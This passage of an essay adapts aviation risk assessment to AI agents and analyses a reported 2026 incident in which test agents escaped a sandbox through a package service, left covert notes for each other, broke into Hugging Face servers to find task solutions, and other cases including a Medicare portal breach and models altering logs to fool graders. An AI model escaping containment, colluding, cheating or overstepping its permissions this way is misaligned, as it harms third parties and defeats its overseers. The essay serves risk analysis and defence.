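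The reviewer and the rollback each count for one SORA-style point, which represents a tenfold reduction. Under the robustness rule, the company would have to prove both. If it only declared that its engineers were careful and its backups worked, a strict assessor would give no credit, and the second setting would have to meet the same requirement as the third.

Rollback should count for a point only if someone notices the fault in time. If a billing fault costs €100,000 an hour and normally goes unnoticed for ten hours, the loss is €1 million. Rolling back after one hour limits the loss to €100,000, which is the required tenfold reduction. Unlike a parachute, which opens before the drone hits anyone, rollback starts after customers have begun to lose money. It does little about a small overcharge that nobody notices for a year, or about money that a thief has already withdrawn.

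The isolated copy has a weakness that the €10 figure hides. At one failure per 100 hours, if even one failure in 100,000 spread to the live system and cost €1 million, it would add

0.01 × 0.00001 × €1,000,000 = €0.10 per hour

and use up the whole target. SORA similarly requires stronger containment for a low-SAIL flight next to a large crowd. A network connection or a forgotten password could therefore matter more than the agent's error rate. The company can look for both directly, without waiting for a failure.

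The target also needs a justification. JARUS based its target on the safety record of crewed aviation, and the company could use the record of its engineers. If 200 engineers together work 400,000 hours in a year and their faulty changes cost €40,000 that year, the rate is €0.10 an hour. But an agent that does ten hours of engineering in one hour makes ten times as many changes, so the same hourly target is ten times as strict for each change. A target per change might be fairer. The company would also need a limit on total harm, because 100 agents running all year at €0.10 an hour could cause €87,600 of expected harm.

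As with the refund agent's ratings, people may disagree about all these figures or adjust them to avoid an expensive safeguard. Sachs (2018), in *A Quantitative Framework for UAV Risk Assessment*, a draft from an Airbus drone project, describes the same problems in aviation and adds that experts may overestimate the risk of unfamiliar operations. Sachs imagines a panel that rates a flight by the chance that a broken drone hits a fuel tank beside a school at recess. The company should at least record how it arrived at €1 million for the payment agent, so that someone with no stake in the launch can check the figure.

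### How many hours without a failure

Testing is a realistic way to prove the permitted rate in the first setting and a hopeless one in the third. If an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and failures are independent, the chance that it gets through T hours without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, the company needs a failure-free test long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

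T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The isolated copy needs 3 / 0.01 = 300 hours of testing, and direct writes need 3 / 0.0000001 = 30 million hours. The reviewed setting needs 300,000 hours if the company tests how often the agent makes a harmful change. A single failure while testing the isolated copy would raise its requirement from 300 hours to about 474.

According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that pace, one person would reach 300 hours in 15 weeks, and nearly 29,000 people would together reach 30 million hours in a year.

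Companies can accumulate hours faster by running many copies of an agent at once, but the benefit is limited. A thousand copies would complete 300 hours in 18 minutes, but those 18 minutes would not include a month-end payment run or a change in the tax rate. The copies would also make the same mistakes, so their hours would not be independent. The same thousand copies would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach 30 million hours. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, so much of the evidence would apply to a system it no longer used.

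Aviation authorities use evidence of this kind at the lower grades. In the UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per km². After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the regulator may approve it for SAIL III and up to 5,000 people per km². SAIL III assumes less than one loss of control in 1,000 hours, and for that rate the formula gives 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 hours. The operator must keep the same operating conditions and show that it has dealt with any new hazards in the denser area.

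The UK CAA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* presents an EASA approach in which extensive functional tests can show that a drone meets many of its design requirements, but only up to SAIL III. By the same formula, SAIL VI would take 3 million hours of testing. The payment agent's second and third settings are both above SAIL III, so such tests would not be enough for them.

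The company can save a lot of testing by measuring its safeguards separately. To test the reviewer, it could secretly insert harmful changes among the real ones. If the reviewer missed one in ten, the chance of catching 29 in a row would be

0.9^29 = 0.047

so 29 catches out of 29 would support the tenfold credit with 95% confidence. That might take a few weeks. Without the reviewer's credit, the agent itself would need 3 million failure-free hours instead of 300,000.

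The inserted faults must be as hard to spot as real ones. Bensalem and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities, so each barrier has to be measured on the cases that got past the one before. If automated tests already catch the obvious mistakes, the company should measure the reviewer only on the subtle ones that remain. Multiplying the barriers' ordinary success rates would overstate the protection if the barriers tend to fail on the same cases. Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound that holds even if the barriers are not independent. If each of three barriers works 99.9% of the time, all three work at least 99.7% of the time. This bound is useful when every barrier has to work, but it doesn't account for one barrier catching what another missed.

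### What could replace a population map

A drone operator can use a map to look up how many people live under a route. The map is valuable partly because the operator did not make it. JARUS recommends that authorities choose the maps, and suggests grid squares at least 200 m wide for flights up to about 150 m high. An operator who finds an error can submit better data. Where no good map exists, the authority can use descriptions such as "suburban".

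No such map exists for the systems an agent can affect, but researchers have proposed some measures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes exposure in its risk score, defined as how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. Exposure counts the ways an attacker could get in, so it is closer to likelihood than to the number of people below a drone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, uses two measures that are closer to harm. The first is how much an action changes and how hard it is to reverse. The second is whether the effects stay within one user's session or spread to systems that many customers share.

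The company could keep an inventory of every system the agent can reach, recording how many customers depend on each one, how much money could move through it in an hour, and how long a full restoration would take. It could group the results in tenfold bands, as SORA does with population density. The inventory would go out of date faster than a population map, because a new password or connection can give the agent access to another system overnight.

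A model provider can observe agents across many customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface. Claude rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications resemble the payment agent's work, and they averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

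These figures help compare kinds of work, but they can't supply the euro amounts in the formula. Anthropic describes the scores as comparative, so a 3.6 does not correspond to any particular loss. Claude could not tell real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The 73% is an upper estimate, because Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. The sample covers only one company's models. The analysis also treats each call separately, so a harmful sequence of calls that each look harmless would not stand out. Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample.

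An average over all customers also doesn't show the risk of a single deployment, just as a country's average population density doesn't show how many people are below a drone flying over a stadium. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, but the payment agent's risk depends on which software it changes.

The study is more helpful for deciding whether to credit a reviewer as a safeguard. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That seems reasonable on an isolated copy, where mistakes are easy to correct later. On a live payment system, an interruption may come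 after the money has moved. On the public interface, people were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. The company should therefore measure its reviewers again every few months, and on difficult changes.

The most useful data would be failures per hour of use for agents with similar permissions. Drone operators have estimated a comparable rate. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper by the Dutch trade association DCRO, used members' records going back to 2011 and a statement from the manufacturer DJI. It estimated that drones leave their operational area about once per 100,000 flight hours, compared with the once per 1,000 that it attributes to JARUS. Regulators may disagree with the estimate, but they have a specific figure to dispute. An AI provider could publish similar figures if customers reported the agents' failures, including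 those a reviewer caught.

### Failures that are not random

The main objection is that failure rates suit machine parts better than software. A manufacturer can run thousands of motors until they wear out and predict how often similar ones will fail. Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic: they come from a flaw in the design and recur until someone changes the design. Methods built on random failure therefore miss these flaws, and Khlaaf considers them even less suitable for AI models.

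The payment agent might, for example, assume that every currency has cents. It would then charge a Japanese customer 500,000 yen instead of 5,000. In a country that uses euros, the agent could run for 30 million hours without showing the flaw. When the company opened in Japan, the agent would get every new customer's bill wrong. The failure rate measured beforehand would still be accurate for the old business, but it would be no use for predicting failures in Japan.

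Attackers raise the failure rate because they look for the conditions that cause a failure. The agent could pass its 300-hour test while nobody was trying to manipulate it. If someone later sent the same agent one malicious file an hour and 5% of those files caused a failure, it would fail at a rate of 0.05 per hour, five times the limit for the isolated copy.

Safety engineers deal with systematic failures in ordinary software by setting a safety integrity level and requiring more rigorous development and checking at each higher level, instead of waiting to count failures. Khlaaf doubts that this is enough for AI. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and many techniques for building confidence in ordinary code do not yet work on models. The company could build the software around its agent to a high standard and still not know how the model would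 handle an unfamiliar invoice.

The best reply is that SORA relies less on measured failure rates than the formula suggests. The SAIL sets the standard of evidence for training, procedures, design and maintenance, so it is much closer to a software integrity level than to a test of how long motors last. As a comment to EASA points out, loss of control in SORA covers human error and adverse operating conditions as well as broken parts.

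Operational design domains also address part of the objection. A systematic flaw can have a fairly stable failure rate while the mix of tasks stays the same, because the tasks that trigger it arrive at a steady rate. The payment agent's domain allows only currencies that its tests cover. Opening in Japan would take the agent outside that domain, so the company would have to test yen before the first customer there paid. The safeguard covers only changes that somebody thought to list. Bensalem and colleagues name gradual change in an agent's surroundings as an open problem, along with non-independent test records and multi-agent systems.

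For attacks, the company can stop estimating how often the agent would resist and assume that it never does. What matters then is how much a manipulated agent could cost. Khlaaf similarly allows assessors to treat a threat as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment. Imagine that separate software, which the agent cannot change, halts all its work once the losses reach €1,000, and that only a person can restart it. If a successful attack happened once in 10,000 hours, the expected harm would be

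€1,000 / 10,000 = €0.10 per hour

which meets the target. Without the cap, the same attack could cost €1 million, or €100 per hour of work. The attack rate is still a guess, and it would rise if the engineer kept restarting the agent without finding the cause. But the company no longer has to guess how well the model resists manipulation.

The cap also reduces the testing needed for direct writes. With at most €1,000 at stake, an acceptable failure rate is one in 10,000 hours, which cuts the failure-free test from 30 million hours to 30,000. Most of what the company must now prove is that the cap detects losses quickly and that the agent can't tamper with it. This is still hard, but engineers can inspect and attack a small piece of ordinary software much more thoroughly than a model. If the company can't build a cap it trusts, the sensible choice is to keep the agent on the isolated copy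 or behind a reviewer.

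## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Keeping the payment agent on an isolated copy protects customers only if the agent can't get out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment the company believed was isolated. They reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot".

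### The test and its safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs these kinds of evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the breach. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

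To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" model that checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which already covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, were not running on these tests either. Removing the classifiers served the purpose of the test, since a blocked request would lower the score, but the monitors could have run without changing the result because they only watch the agent.

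That left isolation as the main protection. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated". Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The agent could install software packages only through an internal service that fetched them from the internet. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used the service to reach the rest of the internet. They also used it to leave notes for each other, although they were supposed to work separately.

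### Two months of warnings

The agents had been misusing the package service since May, during training as well as testing. These are the main dates in OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service, and around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
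| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have gained administrator access to the package service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
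| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' notes or understand their significance. The responders on 27 June had already worked out that agents were using the service to pass messages, but this information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the route that the agents had used to become administrators, but within about a day of the restart the agents had found another way onto the internet.

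Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those warnings, though that account includes details that embarrass the company.

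### How each company found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a combination of security alerts that it uses a language model to sort. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

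Hugging Face also wanted to use AI to analyse the attacker's log, which contained more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it first tried refused because their filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. OpenAI had turned such filters off for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The refusals support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful.

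OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The technical report describes a less impressive discovery. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Otherwise, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done, although Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server and could eventually have revealed the connection.

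### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what can run on its servers. Because the intrusion had spread over a weekend, the company also made sure that a serious alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package service from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then redesigned the environment so that risky code runs in stronger virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. This code may no longer reach the internet through another service, except for a restricted web cache that some workloads need. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour,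 on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but detecting an incident that has already been studied is easier than detecting a new one. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

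### Why the agents kept going

The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat. They guessed that it might store solutions to their tasks, and many of them were stuck. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

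(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its commercial products allow, again to measure their maximum ability.

Most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from public code. They continued because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the intrusion earned them no extra points.

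Agents running on the same model behaved differently. Some read the notes and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An assessment of one agent working alone would have missed this. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly found that a team can behave less safely than a single agent with the same model.

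### What an operation-centric assessment would have said

A closed test appears to be the safest setting because it has no customers, handles no real payments, and is supposed to have no connection to anyone who could be hurt. It resembles the payment agent's isolated copy, the setting with the loosest requirement. An assessor who accepted OpenAI's description could easily have given ExploitGym the lowest risk rating.

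That rating would have depended entirely on containment. Almost any behaviour was harmless if the sandbox worked, but if it failed, the agents could reach millions of computers whose owners did not know about the test. In a comparable case, SORA would require stronger containment and good evidence that it works. OpenAI's own tests of the sandbox might have been enough for medium assurance, but high assurance would have required a competent third party.

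A careful assessor could have found the weakness without knowing about the flaws in the package service. They could have listed everything the sandbox could connect to and asked what an agent could do if it took control of each item. An agent that controlled the package service could reach the internet and leave messages for other agents. This would have been a good reason to let the service contact only approved sites and to give each test its own copy of the service.

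An assessor in April might have considered such an attack far-fetched. But by 5 July the agents had already escaped once and taken over the service that was supposed to limit them, so OpenAI could no longer cite the sandbox's record as evidence of safety. Repairing one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, recommends that developers verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. OpenAI had let its agents resume work within two days of finding the compromise.

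Some published scoring methods would have flagged the test for other reasons. TrustX would probably have put the agents in its highest tier because nobody approved their actions, but that rating doesn't measure whether a sandbox works.

### What a capability test would have said

ExploitGym was a capability test, and OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, so the company knew it was dealing with models skilled at hacking. A capability score could not show that the package service offered them a way out. The score could even mislead, because an agent that looked up the answer might get credit for a task it had not solved, while the much harder attack on Hugging Face earned no credit.

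OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also misdirected attention by requiring safeguards for a High model only before release. The requirement never applies to a model that stays in the laboratory, even though it may have the fewest safeguards there.

A capability test could still have improved the assessment of the operation. A sandbox that holds a model unable to discover new flaws may not hold one that can, so more capable models should have stronger containment. SORA includes a drone's top speed for a similar reason. OpenAI needed to combine what it knew about the model with what it knew about the package service, and different teams may have known about each.

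After the breach, OpenAI also measured how the setting affected the agents' tendency to misbehave. It repeated ExploitGym on the same model with the scaffold and system prompt from its commercial products, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary, and that figure may describe the best case. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a problem at scale. If one run in ten had misbehaved before, one in 1,000 still would, and a single pass through 898 tasks would produce about one such run.

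### Barriers that fail together

OpenAI did have several protections, including the sandbox, controls on outgoing connections and security alerts. People often estimate the combined strength of such barriers by multiplying their failure rates, but the correct formula contains a conditional probability:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 100 tries. If they are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 tries:

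0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that whatever gets past the first barrier gets past the second half the time. The joint failure rate is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

or one in 200, which is 50 times higher. Each barrier still fails only once in 100 tries overall, so tests of each one separately would not reveal the problem.

This can happen even if the barriers share no parts. Imagine that 98% of runs never try to escape, while in the other 2% a stuck and capable agent has a 50% chance of beating any barrier it meets. Each barrier then fails in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of all runs. But an agent that has beaten one barrier must belong to the 2%, so its chance against the next is 50%. Adding barriers helps much less than multiplication suggests:

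| Barriers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure in this example |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 400 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern resembles ExploitGym, where a minority of very hard tasks produced most of the trouble.

A drone that breaks through one boundary is no more skilled at breaking through the next, and it doesn't look for gaps in its fence. An agent pursuing a task may do exactly that, and it can try many times. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, 898 independent runs would have a 59% chance of finding at least one:

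1 − 0.999^898 = 0.59

OpenAI's agents were not independent, because one that found a route to the internet could leave instructions for the rest. A rare success in one run could therefore become common across runs.

Shared components and assumptions made the breach worse. The package service supplied software, carried the agents' messages and provided their way out, and many workloads used the same password for it. The mistaken belief that the environment was isolated may also have made monitoring seem less urgent, in which case it weakened two barriers.

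An agent may also attack the barrier. OpenAI found that some models tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, and the models wrote openly about the deception in their chain of thought. Monitoring the chain of thought is a useful extra barrier as long as models keep reasoning this openly.

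OpenAI concludes that developers need overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and should not assume that any single control is fully robust. To check that the controls are independent, a developer can start its test agents already past one barrier. If testers give an agent full control of the package service and it still can't reach the internet, that is some evidence that the next barrier works even when the first has failed. This test directly measures the conditional probability that the next barrier fails once the first has failed, as Bensalem and colleagues' method requires. The payment agent's company could run a similar test by giving testers the agent's passwords and seeing how far they get from the isolated copy.

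### The Medicare portal and a British test

The review that followed the Hugging Face breach found that an OpenAI agent had already broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to be among them (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

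Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that this agent was working on a health research task, not a hacking test. An assessor who rated the task by its purpose would have seen little danger in looking up health statistics, and less reason to demand strong containment than for ExploitGym. But the agent still had its hacking ability. An operation-centric assessment would have caught the risk only if the assessor had asked what the agent might do when it could not get the data by permitted means.

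The Medicare breach also took much longer to detect than the one at Hugging Face, which noticed its intruder within days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account, says that the company found the activity in mid-August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The notice went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The Medicare breach shows that a developer can't count on the victim to detect and report an intrusion.

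Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during a British cyber test. It did not have to break out of anything to reach them, because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Only the model's understanding of the task could have kept it within the exercise.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how the institute designs tests and their environments. The institute had completed the first phase of this work by 1 October and was resuming most of its testing. Limiting internet access may make a test less realistic, so the institute may learn a little less about what an attacker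 could do with the model. That seems acceptable when the alternative is letting the model attack other people's systems during tests.

### Australia's guidance for test environments

The European Commission is considering whether EU law covers accidents like these. In Australia, the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published practical advice on 12 November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests of AI for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence, particularly if an agent can run code or use networks and passwords, or if testers have weakened its safeguards.

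ASD asks organisations to do four main things:

- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limit permissions, and use passwords that expire soon and that staff can quickly revoke.
- Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate a system or stop a test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use the lessons from incidents to improve later tests.

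Each of these would have helped at OpenAI. Thinking about misuse beforehand could have revealed the risk from the package service, and a group of agents would have been able to do less with short-lived, separate passwords than with one that many workloads shared. The shutdown advice is necessary but would not have been enough on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. An organisation also needs to decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown, as OpenAI has since done with its 30-minute rule.

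ASD warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that its commercial setup can reduce misbehaviour a hundredfold. Good instructions make an agent less likely to try to escape its sandbox, but they don't strengthen the sandbox. A cyber test may also have to switch off some built-in safeguards to produce a useful result, in which case it relies more on containment and monitoring.

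In separate advice from 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, ASD (2026) recommended several overlapping layers of security for agents in general. It also told organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. This is close to SORA's rule that an operator gets credit only for safeguards it can prove. But the advice doesn't define grades of proof, so an organisation still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

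Another gap in the November guidance is that it covers cyber tests but not agents in production, so a developer could read it as irrelevant to an ordinary research task like the one that led to the Medicare breach. ASD's broader advice on agents applies to such tasks, but the instructions for building a test environment are in the November guidance. It would be safer to base strict containment on what an agent can do and what it can reach, whatever its assigned task.

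## Risks that do not depend on deployment

Good containment can stop an agent from breaking into other people's systems, as agents did in the Hugging Face breach, but some harms don't require a break-in. In December 2026, two AI companies announced discoveries that could affect people who have never used their models.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography hides information with mathematical algorithms and secret keys. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists bank logins, private calls and cities' electrical grids among the things cryptography protects.

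On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the remedy is to replace the algorithms.

The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

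Three US agencies responded on 2 December, before the companies' statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they acknowledged the discoveries and said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The new weaknesses don't affect the US standards for post-quantum algorithms.

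Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. The NCSC did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

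The threat could still become serious. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If the company with the payment agent sends records that must stay secret for ten years, and needs two years to change its encryption, the last records it sends under the old system must stay secret until year 12. An attack that becomes practical before then would expose some records that should still be secret.

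A risk score for a customer's deployment would include none of this. When the researchers found the weaknesses, the models had no customers, so there were no customer permissions or safeguards to assess. The company's payment records would be in the same danger even if it had never used an AI agent. SORA leaves dangerous cargo to a separate approval, and dangerous findings probably need one too.

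A capability test comes closer to capturing this risk than an assessment of deployment does, because the companies found the weaknesses by testing what their models could do. But the testing itself produced dangerous knowledge, and that danger no longer depends on the model. If Anthropic deleted the model, the finding would still be in the researchers' notes.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it with any tools and instructions. Many commercial safeguards are separate software, which the thief can leave out. Someone who stole the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, would have it without the filters, the vetting or Anthropic's monitoring. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, but further training can weaken those refusals.

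An invented example shows how much a deployment score could leave out. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals a model's weights, and a theft would cause €10 billion of harm. The expected harm is €100 million a year, or €10,000 for each of the developer's 10,000 customers. The payment agent's target of €0.10 an hour allows only €876 a year, even if the agent runs nonstop. The agent's €10,000 share of the theft risk would be more than 11 times that.

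It would make little sense to assign a share of the risk of weight theft to a company that deploys an agent, since cancelling the agent would not make theft any less likely. The developer controls the security of the weights, so the risk belongs in an assessment of the developer.

Weights do have one practical advantage over research findings, which is their size. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, a thief has to copy 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10⁹ bits per second, this takes

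8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing. A mathematical attack might fit in a few pages, so the same limit would hardly delay its theft. VandeHei reports that some US intelligence officials fear China could steal the cryptography work, and points out that the AI companies are responsible for their own security.

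Containment can do very little after a model is stolen, because the model keeps working and the thief can make more copies.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them without stealing them. Publishing also has benefits. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face's servers, the company used an open-weight model instead.

A company can still assess its own use of an open-weight model. If it uses the model to summarise documents on a machine with no network connection, a low risk score is as reasonable as it would be for a closed model. But that score doesn't apply to anyone else who downloads the weights, who may connect the model to hacking tools or train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

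Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between a model's contextual, reachable and absolute capabilities. An assessment of one deployment covers the contextual capabilities and, if the assessor is careful, the reachable ones. Once the weights are public, somebody could provide almost any resource the model lacks, so the publisher has to consider its absolute capabilities, which are much harder to test.

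An average across users would also be misleading. If 100,000 people download a model and 99.99% use it harmlessly, ten do not. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, those ten matter more than everyone else. The publisher also has to consider later improvements, because better scaffolds or further training could make the model more dangerous than it was in the original tests, and removing the download page wouldn't recall the copies people already have.

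Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that publishing most models adds little risk because equally capable ones are already available. This argument doesn't work for the first open model with a dangerous ability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found closed models only slightly ahead of open ones, and warns that with such a narrow gap, dangerous abilities could spread before anyone has developed adequate safeguards.

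### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model can acquire some of the same abilities even though its developer never had access to the stronger model's weights. The practice is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

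OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models by training on their outputs. Developers also use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, so using the technique doesn't by itself indicate wrongdoing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a model's performance depends on a competitor's outputs, because they would have to compare similar models trained with and without those outputs.

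A deployment score would probably miss distillation because each account can look harmless. Suppose a developer opens 1,000 accounts and collects 500 answers a day from each for 60 days:

1,000 × 500 × 60 = 30 million answers

Each account looks like a busy customer whose tool only writes text, so an assessor would rate its risk about as low as the summariser's. Only the provider can see all the accounts and notice that they ask similar questions.

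Filters on the original model limit what another developer can copy. If Fable sends a flagged biology question to a weaker model, for example, the other developer gets the weaker model's answer. But skill in programming or general reasoning could still carry over to the new model, and the other developer decides which safeguards that model has. A provider can close the accounts used for copying when it discovers them, but it can't take back the answers it has already given.

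### A flaw in every copy

Copies of a model share its mistakes. If the payment agent gets Japanese bills wrong because of its model, other companies' billing agents that use the same model may have the same fault, even if each company has assessed its agent separately. An attacker's hidden instruction that works against one copy may also work against many others.

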